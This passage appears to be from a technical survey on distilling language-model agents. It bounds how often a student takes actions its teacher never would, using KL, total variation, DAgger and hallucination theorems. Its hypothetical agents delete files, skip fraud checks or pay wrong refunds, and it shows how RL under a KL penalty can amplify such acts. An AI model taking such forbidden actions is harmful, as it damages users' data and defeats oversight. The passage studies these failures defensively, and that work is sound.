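Only 0.105 (forward) and 1.68 (reverse) are KL divergences between whole runs. The concealment adds almost nothing to forward KL on the teacher's histories, because the teacher almost never has a deletion to report. One in ten of the student's runs contains a deletion, so on the student's histories the concealment adds 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.069 nats to forward KL. It adds almost nothing to reverse KL on the teacher's histories, for the same reason as before, so anyone who mistook that value, 1.06, for the reverse KL between whole runs would underestimate how far the student is from its teacher.

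Both mixed sums are zero only if the student matches the teacher on every trajectory, so they have the right optimum for a student that can copy the teacher perfectly. For a student that cannot, the KL bounds on bad events do not apply directly to either sum.

### Total variation and leaving the teacher's support

A weaker guarantee holds for all four combinations, because total variation over a run is at most the sum of the average per-step distances:

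TV(P, Q) ≤ Σ E_Q[TV(P(· | h_t), Q(· | h_t))]

The proof uses a series of hybrid policies. Hybrid k follows the student for the first k steps and the teacher after that, so hybrid 0 is the teacher and hybrid T is the student. Hybrids k − 1 and k differ only in which policy acts at step k. Both follow the student before that step and the teacher after it, so the total variation distance between them is at most the per-step distance at step k, averaged over the student's histories. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the teacher and the student is at most the sum of these averages over all T steps.

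*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) proves the bound in this order. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) builds its hybrids in the opposite order, with the teacher acting first, and the same argument gives a bound on the teacher's histories. The argument fails for KL itself because KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

Pinsker's inequality converts a per-step KL in either direction into a bound on the per-step total variation. If the per-step KLs over T steps add up to S, total variation over the whole trajectory is at most √(TS/2). For a matched pair, meaning forward KL on teacher histories or reverse KL on student histories, the chain rule gives a tighter bound of √(S/2). To guarantee a total variation of at most 1% over 10,000 tokens, the average KL per token can be at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats with a matched pair and 2 × 10⁻¹² nats otherwise.

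For acts that the teacher never takes, the mixed objectives do much better than this. Call the student's probability of acting outside the teacher's support at a history its leaked mass there. If the student ever leaves the support, it must do so for the first time at some step, and the chance of that at step t is at most the average leaked mass at that step. Adding up the steps gives

Q(ever leaves the support) ≤ Σ E_Q[leaked mass at h_t]

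The leaked mass has to be averaged over the student's histories. Suppose a teacher opens a system folder in one run in a million and never deletes anything there, while its student opens the folder in almost every run and always deletes something. The leaked mass averaged over the teacher's histories is one in a million, yet the student deletes system files in almost every run.

Forward KL at a history is at least the leaked mass there. The sum of forward KLs on the student's histories is therefore an upper bound on the chance of ever leaving the teacher's support, with no square root and no extra factor of T. Reverse KL on the teacher's histories also protects against actions outside the support when the teacher's zeros are exact. If the sum of reverse KLs is finite, the student stays within the support after every history the teacher can reach, so by induction it stays within the support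 for the whole run. As before, this protection weakens when the teacher's probabilities are tiny rather than zero.

### Ten thousand tokens

A divergence of 0.01 nats per token sounds small. Over 10,000 tokens it adds up to 100 nats, and a student can do something its teacher never does in practically every run without exceeding that. The table gives the highest possible chance of such an act, 1 − exp(−KL), when training reports an average forward KL on the teacher's histories:

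| Forward KL per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.99% | no limit |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.10% | 1.0% |

To guarantee that the probability of such acts stays below 1% over 10,000 tokens, forward KL must be at most about one millionth of a nat per token. For an agent that writes a million tokens, the limit is a hundred-millionth. The limit on reverse KL is only a little looser when the teacher's probabilities are not exactly zero. If the teacher commits such an act once in a million runs, keeping the student below 1% requires a reverse KL of at most about 0.08 nats for the whole run, or eight millionths of a nat per token over 10,000 tokens.

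Real students are probably far from these figures. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, the reverse-KL student's cross-entropy on real text was 0.28 nats per token higher than the forward-KL student's. The text's entropy is the same for both, and KL divergence is never negative, so the reverse-KL student's forward KL from the text was at least 0.28 nats per token, or 280 nats over a thousand tokens. This is a divergence from human text rather than from the teacher, and reverse-KL students do worst on forward KL, but 0.28 nats per token is still hundreds of thousands of times larger than a guarantee over 10,000 tokens would allow.

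If a developer can recognise the forbidden actions, they can leave harmless differences in wording out of the sum. At each step of the student's own runs, a program adds the probability that the student gives to forbidden actions to a running total. By the argument used for leaked mass, the average total per run is an upper bound on the probability that the student ever takes a forbidden action during a run. This works only for violations that a program can spot in a single action, such as a delete command, and only if the runs come from the conditions in which the student will operate.

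### Compounding errors

Imitation-learning research studied long runs well before research on language-model distillation did. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes students that learn only from the teacher's histories. Suppose each step in a run of T steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the student picks a different action from the teacher with probability ε, averaged over the teacher's histories. The student's expected total penalty can then exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps where the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps it can affect. For example, once a self-driving car has drifted off the road, its camera shows views that no recording of good driving contains, so its next decision is likely to be wrong too.

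*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which the quadratic growth does occur. A student predicts a sequence one output at a time, with an error rate of ε when it sees the correct previous output. In use, it sees its own previous output instead, so one error makes every later output wrong until a second error cancels it. With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the student would average 0.1 mistakes if it always saw the correct previous output, but it averages about 47 when it sees its own. Doubling the length to 2,000 steps raises that average to about 176.

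The second factor of T arises because the total cost of a run can be as high as T. The probability of a single bad event cannot exceed 1, and the total variation bound limits its increase to Tε even when the student learns only from the teacher's histories. For requirements of the form Q(B) ≤ δ, the bound therefore grows only linearly with the length of the run. The KL version also has an extra factor of T for totals but not for event probabilities. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) shows that with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the average totals of two policies differ by at most T√(KL/2). At a whole-run KL of 0.01 nats, the probability of any event can shift by at most about 7 percentage points, but the average total over 10,000 steps can shift by as much as 707.

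The remedy proposed by Ross and colleagues is to train on the histories that the student actually reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds:

1. Run the teacher, record its actions and train a first student on them.
2. Run the current student and record the histories it reaches, optionally letting the teacher take some of the actions.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do at each of those histories.
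4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new student on the whole set and return to step 2.

At the end, the program keeps the student that does best in validation. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

If the student's error rate on its own histories is ε, its expected cost exceeds the teacher's by at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows linearly with T, but if one mistake ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, which gives the same quadratic bound as before.

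The same formula works for the probability of a bad event, with u as the most that one wrong action can raise that probability. For example, suppose a student model drives a car for 1,000 steps with an error rate of 0.0001. If that rate was measured on the teacher's histories, the student's crash rate could be up to 10 percentage points above the teacher's. If it was measured on the student's own histories, and one wrong turn of the wheel raises the chance of a crash by at most 1 percentage point when the teacher drives from there, the limit is 0.1 points. If the wrong action is deleting files that have no backup, u is 1 and on-policy labelling does not improve the limit.

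After roughly uT rounds, DAgger's guarantee is uTε plus a constant, where ε is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight over all the collected histories. If no available student can fit the teacher on those histories, ε stays large. The constant is negligible beside a total loss in the hundreds but not beside a probability, so a safety guarantee would need many more rounds to shrink it. Step 2 also lets an unfinished student act, which is safe only in a simulator or with something to stop it.

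Agarwal and colleagues based GKD on this line of work, replacing the expert's chosen action with the teacher's token probabilities. Their on-policy version with forward KL fits the theorem closely. If the teacher always takes the same action after a given history, the forward KL there is at least the student's probability of choosing another action, so the measured loss can be used as ε. They start from a student that already writes reasonable text, because the teacher's corrections are of little use on gibberish.

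### When longer runs cost nothing extra

The T²ε bound takes the error rate as given, but the error rate depends on how much the student has learned, and longer recordings contain more of the teacher's decisions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that with the log loss these two effects can cancel. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result using squared Hellinger distance, which is another measure of the difference between two distributions:

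H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(trajectory) − √Q(trajectory))²

Assume realizability, meaning that the set of policies the student can represent contains the teacher. Let N be the number of policies in that set. After maximum likelihood on n teacher runs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

H²(P, Q) ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n

The bound does not contain T, the number of steps in a run. If an event never happens under the teacher, its probability under the student is at most H². With a million candidate policies, 10,000 runs and δ = 1%, that limit is 0.37%, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. So behaviour cloning does not always suffer from compounding error. Rohatgi and colleagues report that Foster, Block and Misra found that log loss scales better with the length of a run than squared error or a count of mistakes, even under realizability.

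Dependence on T can return through N, because ln N grows with the number of steps if the student uses separate parameters for each one. A language model avoids this by using the same weights at every step. Di and colleagues analyse the opposite extreme, a student that stores a separate distribution for every possible history. Training on teacher histories brings this student steadily closer to its forward-KL target, but their bound grows with the number of histories, and a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens.

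The theorem also doesn't give useful numbers for a large network. A billion 16-bit weights have so many possible settings that a simple count of them would require about two trillion teacher runs to limit never-events to 1%. Networks generalise from far less data than such counts suggest, but this theorem doesn't justify trusting any particular network.

### When no available student matches the teacher

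Realizability is a doubtful assumption in distillation, since the student is usually much smaller than the teacher. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that without it, maximum likelihood can pick a poor student even with unlimited data. The best available student can have a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the teacher while maximum likelihood picks one with a squared distance on the order of Tε². This scaling holds until the chosen student has little in common with the teacher.

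An example shows how. An assistant writes 10,000 tokens per run, and one user in 10,000 writes in Finnish. Training has to choose between two students:

- The first copies the teacher perfectly in every other language. In Finnish it writes harmless nonsense, giving each of the teacher's tokens a hundredth of the probability that the teacher gives it.
- The second copies the teacher in every language, but at each token it has a probability of 0.0004 of issuing a command to delete files, which the teacher never does.

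The forward KL of the first student is 0.0001 × 10,000 × ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, and that of the second is 10,000 × ln(1/0.9996) ≈ 4.0 nats. Maximum likelihood therefore favors the second student, even though it deletes files in 98% of runs, while the first fails in only one run in 10,000 and never deletes anything. Forward KL counts the first student's error again at every token of a run that has already gone wrong, whereas a safety measure counts the failed run once.

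Rohatgi and colleagues show that the damage is at most proportional to T ln W, where W is the largest ratio of teacher to student probability at any step. If a student can give zero probability to something the teacher does, W is infinite and the guarantee disappears. Their repair suits distillation, because it uses the teacher's probabilities for its own actions. It replaces Q(a | h) in the log loss with

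(1 − λ) Q(a | h) + λ P(a | h)

which caps the ratio at 1/λ. They set λ very small, which leaves a factor of T multiplied by a logarithm. In the Finnish example, where W is only 100, so small a λ would not change the choice. An even mixture would: the students would score about 0.7 and 2.0 nats, and training would choose the one that never deletes.

No loss that treats the steps separately can remove the factor of T in every case. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this even for learners that know the teacher's policy exactly. Their proof also covers some on-policy methods, including one that trains a separate policy for each step on the histories that the policies for earlier steps produce. In their worst case, the best student differs from the teacher by a squared Hellinger distance of only 2^−T, so the theorem does not settle whether the factor can be removed when the mismatch is much larger,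 as is typical in distillation.

The ρ-estimator, from statistics, avoids the factor of T. It compares each candidate policy with every rival over whole trajectories, using a bounded score in place of the logarithm. In the Finnish example, a run that has gone wrong would count against the first student once, however many tokens it had. The search over pairs of policies makes the method impractical for large networks, but picking the best of a few trained students this way takes little compute. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can do much better than the factor of T, even for a simple class of sequence models. This result assumes that the learner is given only the teacher's samples, and they leave open whether a learner that is also given the teacher's probabilities could do better.

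## Why a likelihood-trained student acts where its teacher never would

Forward KL averages only over the teacher's actions. Because probabilities sum to one, any probability the student gives to actions the teacher never takes is missing from the actions the teacher does take. Forward KL penalises this shortfall, but the penalty doesn't depend on which actions received the missing probability. The common explanation that forward KL ignores whatever a student does outside its teacher's support is therefore not quite right.

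### The size of a leak and where it goes

Write S for the teacher's support at some history and ℓ for the student's leaked mass there. Then

KL(P||Q) = ln [1/(1 − ℓ)] + KL(P||Q_S)

where Q_S is the student's distribution within S, rescaled to sum to one. *$D^2$-OPD* (2026) uses the same split, with the teacher's K most likely tokens in place of its support. The left-hand term depends only on the total leak, and the right-hand term depends only on what happens inside S.

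In a variant of the example, the disk assistant has a fourth possible action, listing the folder's contents again, which wastes a second. The teacher never relists the contents and never deletes.

| Student | Archive | Ask | List again | Delete | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wastes time | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Deletes files | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.105 |

At this history, the two students give every teacher sample the same likelihood, so no amount of teacher data would favour the harmless one.

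Further training should shrink either leak, but more and more slowly. The gradient of forward KL with respect to a forbidden action's logit equals the student's probability of taking that action, so the correction weakens as the probability falls. Under plain gradient descent, the probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so reaching one in a million takes about a thousand times as many steps as reaching one in a thousand.

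Apart from slow convergence, there are four main reasons a student may act where its teacher never would: it is too small to match the teacher, its softmax cannot output zero, its training sample is finite, and it encounters histories that training never covered.

### A student too small for its teacher

The steering student put 19% of its probability on the obstacle because it had to cover two curves with one. Language models can have the same problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Whether the prompt is "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. It must therefore give "her mind" the same probability after both prompts, and likewise for "his mind". If the two prompts are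 equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it has learned from.

Modern language models use far more context, but their last layer still limits which distributions they can produce. It multiplies a hidden state of d numbers by a fixed matrix to get one logit per token. The model's log-probabilities form a table with a row for each token and a column for each history. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) explains that the rank of this table (the number of independent patterns needed to build all its columns) is at most d + 1. A language-model teacher has the same kind of limit, but its d is usually larger than the student's. A student with d = 1,024 cannot in general reproduce the table of a teacher with d = 4,096.

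When the mismatch is severe, most of what the student does can be wrong. Suppose an agent issues refunds to ten customers equally often, and each customer is owed a different amount. The teacher always pays the right amount. The student can learn how often each customer and each amount occurs, but it picks them independently. To minimize forward KL, it must choose each customer and each amount one time in ten, so 90% of its refunds are wrong. With a hundred customers, 99% would be wrong. An equally limited student could always be right by paying only one customer the amount owed, but its forward KL would be infinite, compared with ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats for the student that is usually wrong.

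*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a model that can only spread its probability evenly over a rectangle. Maximum likelihood picks the smallest rectangle containing all the data, even if most of that rectangle is invalid. The paper adds that trigram models long gave real text much higher likelihood than hand-built grammars did, although the trigram models typically generated nonsense.

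### Outputs that are never zero

A softmax gives every token some probability, but that probability can be very small. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and every wrong token has a logit 20 below the right one's. Each wrong token then has a probability of about two in a billion, and together they have a probability of about one in ten thousand. Over 10,000 tokens, the student would produce at least one wrong token in about 64% of runs. If the gap were 30, the combined probability of the wrong tokens would be about five in a billion per token.

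Likelihood training gives a model a reason to keep the gap small. If a word turns up to which the model gave almost no probability, the loss is enormous. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, argue that a model which can't work out exactly which words are impossible therefore hedges by putting a little probability on all of them. They describe the result as a mixture:

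Q(a | h) = λ P(a | h) + (1 − λ) U(a | h)

Here U is close to uniform over the vocabulary and λ is near 1. This is an idealisation, since real errors also favour plausible but wrong words. It fits the excess entropy of OLMo 2, but other ways a model could be too random would fit it too.

*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that an unfiltered softmax teacher also never assigns a probability of exactly zero. With such a teacher, a leak is the amount by which the student's probability exceeds the teacher's tiny one.

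### Actions missing from the sample

An action that never appears in the data may be forbidden or just rare. A Bayesian imitator averages over the candidate teachers that the data has not ruled out. Some of these may take the action, so the imitator gives it some probability even if the real teacher would never take it. Kalai and Vempala (2023) use the same ambiguity in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to prove a lower bound on how often a calibrated language model states falsehoods.

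The argument starts from the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the chance that the next sample is something new. This chance is about the share of existing samples that occur exactly once, because a sample removed at random is absent from the rest only if it occurred once.

A model is calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives probability z, the average true probability is also z. Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements of this kind at least roughly the missing mass. It can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With 99% probability over the training data,

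rate of falsehoods ≥ share of one-off facts − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of documents. With a million documents, 20% one-off facts and a million possible falsehoods per fact, a calibrated model makes false statements at least 19% of the time.

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact and that the training data contains no errors. It also assumes that, given the data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability. Kalai and Vempala relax this to allow differences of up to a factor r, which multiplies the third term. The bound doesn't cover facts that appear several times or follow from a rule, such as arithmetic. *Innovation* (2026) separates two easily confused conclusions. If the missing mass exceeds the error terms, a calibrated model must make some false statements,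 and their rate will be approximately the missing mass.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later derived a more general bound by treating generation as a classification problem. Suppose there are |V| valid responses and |E| errors, and the teacher produces only valid ones. A test set consists half of teacher responses and half of errors chosen uniformly at random. Use the student as a classifier by calling a response valid if the student's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|. If this misclassifies a share m of the test set, then

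error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probabilities that student and teacher give to the responses above the threshold. The proof counts errors on each side of the threshold:

- Let f be the share of errors above it. There are f × |E| of them, each with a probability above 1/|E|, so the student produces them with a total probability of at least f.
- Let g be the teacher's probability of responding below the threshold. The student's probability of doing so is at least g − δ. Valid responses account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are at most |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each. The rest are errors.

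Adding the two gives the bound, because f + g = 2m. Cross-entropy training tends to make δ small, because if δ were not zero, scaling the probabilities of all responses above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss.

This version also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". For birthdays, each prompt has 364 wrong answers. If 20% of the training examples have prompts that are answered only once in the data, the theorem implies that a calibrated model's error rate is at least 7.7% with a million training examples and at least 18% with a hundred million. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

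These theorems apply to forbidden actions only if the actions are arbitrary in the same sense. "Never delete without permission" is a rule that a student can learn without seeing every file, so the theorems don't imply that the student must sometimes break it. But suppose an assistant must send each document to the one authorised address out of a thousand, and the teacher knows all the addresses, so it never asks. If 20% of the training examples concern documents that occur only once, about 20% of new requests will concern documents the student has never seen. The student doesn't know the addresses for these documents, but likelihood training still favours guessing over asking, because the teacher never asks. Spreading the probability evenly over the addresses gives a loss of ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats on such a document, compared with 11.5 for asking the user 99% of the time and otherwise guessing.

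Distillation allows two remedies that learning from a fixed body of text does not. A developer can ask the teacher about more documents, which reduces the missing mass, and can follow likelihood training with another stage. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues stress, a system that answers from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, though it isn't calibrated to the text it was imitating.

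### Breadth against validity

The missing-mass bounds depend on the distribution of the data. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (*On the Limits of Language Generation*, 2024) instead ask what an algorithm can achieve with unlimited samples. The set of valid responses is infinite and unknown, but it belongs to a countable list of candidate sets. A generator is consistent if, with probability approaching one as the number of samples grows, it can produce only valid responses. It has breadth if, in the same limit, it can produce every valid response not already in the data. Breadth corresponds to a finite forward KL, and consistency to a finite reverse KL.

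Their theorem says that for most interesting lists of candidates, no generator in a very broad class achieves both. A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a teacher chooses among actions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Either it may take all of them or exactly one is forbidden, and the student sees only what the teacher does. Consider two strategies:

- A student that rules nothing out is right if there is no forbidden action. If there is one, this student always retains some chance of taking it.
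- A student that rules out the lowest number it has not yet seen will eventually settle on the forbidden action, if there is one. If there isn't, it always excludes something the teacher does.

The theorem states that no strategy is right in every case if the list of candidates is not "identifiable in the limit", meaning that no algorithm could eventually identify the right candidate from samples alone. The proof also requires that a program can decide whether the generator could ever produce a given response, which holds for any model that writes one token at a time. Later proofs extended the result beyond such generators.

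The theorem has a serious weakness as a safety result because it considers only whether an output is possible, not how likely it is. An unfiltered softmax student gives every action some probability, so it is inconsistent from the start, and the theorem treats a forbidden action with a 10% probability the same as one with a probability of one in a trillion. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows a generator to err at a stated rate and finds that errors and breadth do not always trade off smoothly. For some lists of candidates, a generator can achieve a certain breadth at a certain error rate, but allowing more errors would not increase its breadth, and reducing its breadth would not lower its error rate.

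Kalavasis and colleagues prove, however, that consistency and breadth are compatible for every countable list if the data includes negative examples, meaning invalid responses labelled as such. In distillation, the teacher's probabilities can supply these labels. In the numbered example, an action is forbidden if the teacher gives it probability zero. The obstacle therefore comes from learning from samples alone, as anyone must when distilling a model that returns only text.

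### After the first deviation

When a student takes an action its teacher never would, it reaches a history that the teacher never reaches. Forward KL over the teacher's runs limits the chance of that first action, but off-policy training does not constrain what the student does next.

Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of which words followed the previous four in training. They smoothed it by mixing in a uniform distribution over words. Its text is locally coherent until it draws a word with a count of zero. The last four words then form a sequence that never occurred in training, so the model draws the next word from the uniform distribution alone, and a passage about a metabolic disorder turns into a string of unrelated words. Neural networks generalise to new sequences far better than tables of counts do, but the training loss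 does not measure how well.

Suppose a student's leaked mass is one in ten thousand per token on the teacher's histories, and one half at every token after its first departure. Over 10,000 tokens, its forward KL is about 1 nat. Judging by the leak on teacher histories, we would expect about one off-support token per run, but the student's own runs average about 1,840. Even a leak onto a harmless action can therefore lead to a harmful one. The student that lists the folder a second time must then choose its next action after a history absent from its training data, and it may choose deletion.

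### Asking an oracle what is invalid

One repair for a student that is too small is to add information about what to avoid. Hanneke and colleagues give the learner an oracle, which says whether a given output is invalid. For computer code this could be a compiler, and for an agent it could be a sandbox or a person. They also cap the log loss at some maximum M, so that a model may give zero probability to part of what the teacher does. Their algorithm works as follows:

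1. Draw samples from the teacher.
2. Find the model with the lowest loss on them that gives zero probability to every output known to be invalid.
3. Generate outputs from this model and ask the oracle about each.
4. If all are valid, stop and return the model. Otherwise, add the invalid ones to the list and go back to step 2.
5. If no model has passed after a set number of rounds, pick the model from a random round. Whenever it generates something that no later model could produce, replace it with a fixed valid output.

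The resulting model has a loss within ε₁ of the best fully valid model in the family and an invalid rate of at most ε₂. With N models in the family, this takes on the order of (M²/ε₁²) ln N teacher samples and (M²/(ε₁²ε₂)) ln N oracle queries. For a million models, M = 10, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.001, that is about 140,000 samples and 140 million queries, ignoring constant factors. A compiler could answer that many queries, but people could not. Each tenfold reduction in the invalid rate requires ten times as many queries.

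Step 5 matters because its output may not belong to the original family. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner required to return a member of the family can need exponentially many queries in the number of dimensions, even for uniform distributions over boxes. A developer who wants a single small network as the student imposes the same requirement.

The guarantee is also relative to the best valid model in the family, which for the refund agent pays one customer and neglects the other nine. Step 2 needs models that can assign a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax can't do without a filter. Allowing the best model some invalid outputs removes that requirement, but the number of queries then grows with the cube of 1/ε₂, and the paper's algorithm for this case may take too long to run.

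*Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) gives less pessimistic results for two easier cases. If the model family contains the true distribution, minimising log loss gives valid outputs, and demanding a lower invalid rate adds little to the number of samples needed. If the valid region has a simple enough shape, a limited number of queries often suffices. In distillation, the model family of a much smaller student usually does not contain the teacher's distribution, so the first result usually does not apply.

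### Truncated sampling

Most language models already discard unlikely tokens when they generate text. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the mixture proposed by Hewitt and colleagues, the uniform part gives each wrong token very little probability, so truncating at a low threshold can remove that part without losing much else.

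Finlayson and colleagues prove that a threshold can work even without assuming a uniform leak. Suppose the student gives every token at least exp(−δ) times the teacher's probability. The tokens in the teacher's support then together get at least exp(−δ) of the student's probability, which leaves at most 1 − exp(−δ) for all the others. Discarding every token with probability at or below that bound therefore removes everything outside the teacher's support. The disk student gives archiving and asking 0.9 times the teacher's probabilities, so the threshold is 0.10, which removes deletion and keeps both permitted actions.

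But if the teacher asks only 5% of the time, a student with the same fault would archive with probability 0.855, delete with 0.10 and ask with 0.045. Any threshold that removes deletion, including 0.10, now removes the question too, because deletion is more likely. To get around this, Finlayson and colleagues use the last layer's matrix to identify unlikely tokens that must belong to the true support. In pilot tests, their method beat threshold sampling when both were set to produce text with little randomness.

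Truncation is good at removing low-probability noise but not at removing a specific bad behavior. Nobody knows δ for a real student, so developers choose thresholds by the quality of the text. Hewitt and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.0009, at which the original disk student would still delete files one time in ten. Top-p at 0.95 would also keep deletion as an option, since archiving and asking add up to only 0.90. The same setting can also remove too much. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 discards every alternative, including "was". It would discard a safeguard with a probability of 4% in the same way.

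### Masking forbidden actions

A mask sets the probability of listed actions to zero and rescales the rest. Masking deletion makes the disk student match its teacher exactly at that history, whatever caused the student to give deletion some probability. Masking is the most reliable remedy when a program can recognise the action.

A mask fails when a permitted action has the same effect as the forbidden one. A student that cannot delete a file can overwrite it with an empty one. The refund agent is even harder to mask, because no customer or amount is forbidden on its own. The mask would have to check the amount against the customer, which requires the table of correct refunds that the student failed to learn.

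### The teacher's full probabilities and reverse KL

The teacher's full distribution shows whether an unseen action is forbidden or just rare, at each history where the student is compared with it. Forward KL makes little use of this information. Raising the teacher's probability for an action from zero to one in ten million changes the loss's gradient with respect to that action's logit by one ten-millionth.

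Comparing only the top k tokens can make leaks worse. *Tail-Aware Top-$k$ On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that rescaling the top k probabilities to sum to one raises the student's probability on all other tokens and lowers its accuracy. Adding a tail bucket, which holds the total probability of those other tokens, brings that probability close to zero. But the loss depends only on the bucket's total, so it is again the same whether the student puts that probability on listing a folder a second time or on deleting its contents.

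Reverse KL penalizes overuse of an action more heavily when the teacher is less likely to take it. Suppose the teacher lists the folder again one time in a thousand and deletes one time in a million. One student lists the folder again with probability 0.10, another deletes with probability 0.10, and each takes the other action as often as the teacher does. Reverse KL is 0.37 nats for the first student and 1.06 for the second, while forward KL is about 0.1 nats for both. Adding a reverse term therefore helps whenever the teacher avoids dangerous actions more strictly than harmless ones. But the teacher's probability is only a proxy for danger, because a typing error that the teacher makes one time in a million incurs the same penalty as deletion.

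The reverse term also has practical limits. If training estimates it from sampled actions, a forbidden act that the student takes one time in a million will probably not appear in 100,000 samples, and so will receive no direct penalty. Mixing the two divergences also cannot make up for a student that is too limited to match the teacher. If the teacher never pays a wrong refund, a student that picks customer and amount independently must either pay some wrong amounts or never pay some customers whom the teacher pays, so its loss is infinite under any mixture.

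### Bad runs made of ordinary steps

Truncating or masking single actions does not catch runs in which every step is something the teacher might have done. Suppose an agent processes twenty invoices, and the teacher skips the fraud check on each with probability 5%, independently. The teacher skips all twenty about once in 10^26 runs. A student behaves the same way until it skips a check, but after skipping one it skips the next with probability 90%. The student skips all twenty in about 0.7% of runs.

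No threshold at or below 5% would remove any of these skips, and a mask that forbids skipping would also remove something the teacher legitimately does. The student's leaked mass is zero throughout. Its forward KL is only about 1.9 nats for the whole run, because the teacher seldom reaches the histories where the two differ. The student reaches those histories far more often, so reverse KL over its own runs is about 10.8 nats, and on-policy training with reverse KL would most strongly discourage the habit. A program that stops the run after three skipped checks would prevent the habit entirely, but only if someone had anticipated the need to count them.

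## Bayesian imitators and imitators that ask for help

A Bayesian imitator averages over a list of candidate teachers. With unlimited computing power, it would avoid some causes of leaks, because it would be large enough to match its teacher and could give forbidden actions a probability of exactly zero. It would still leak because it learns from a finite sample.

### A small total loss and a large leak

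Give each candidate P_i a prior weight w_i, with the weights adding up to one. The imitator's probability for a trajectory is the weighted average

Q(trajectory) = Σ w_i × P_i(trajectory)

If the real teacher P is on the list with weight w, then w × P(trajectory) is one term of this sum, and the other terms can't be negative. So the teacher is never more than 1/w times as likely as the imitator to produce any trajectory, and averaging the log ratio over the teacher's runs gives

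KL(P||Q) ≤ ln(1/w)

With a million equally weighted candidates, the limit is 13.8 nats, however long the trajectory. The trajectory can include all the runs that the imitator learns from, so over 10,000 teacher runs, its forward KL averages at most 0.0014 nats per run. Its probability of an act that the teacher never takes therefore averages at most 0.14% per run. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) points out that a learner that follows only the most probable candidate usually has a much weaker error bound, proportional to 1/w instead of ln(1/w).

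Before any training, though, the leak can be almost total. Sampling a run from Q is the same as drawing one candidate at random, according to the weights, and following it for the whole run. If every wrong candidate is certain to do something the teacher never does, Q puts 1 − w of its probability on trajectories the teacher never produces. This is the largest leak that a forward KL of ln(1/w) allows.

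Training shrinks the leak by taking weight away from candidates that predict badly, but it doesn't change the relative weights of candidates that predict equally well. Suppose one candidate never deletes files, and another never deletes files unless the disk is completely full. If no disk filled up during training, the odds between the two are unchanged.

### Amplifying the leak

Developers often train an imitator further by reinforcement learning, while penalizing or limiting the new policy's reverse KL from the imitator. This is meant to keep the new policy close to trusted behaviour when the reward is imperfect. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail when the starting policy is only an imitation of the trusted policy.

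The constraint keeps KL(R||Q) small, where R is the policy trained on reward, and maximum likelihood has made KL(P||Q) small. A safety argument needs KL(R||P) to be small, but that doesn't follow from the other two, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. In the paper's counterexample, P never takes some action, while Q and R both take it with probability ε/2, for some ε of at most 1. Then KL(R||Q) is zero and KL(P||Q) is less than ε, but KL(R||P) is infinite.

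A reward-maximizer can also make the action much more common than it was under the student. Suppose the student deletes files in a share ℓ of its runs. A policy that deletes files in every run, and otherwise behaves as the student does in the runs where it deletes, has

KL(R||Q) = ln(1/ℓ)

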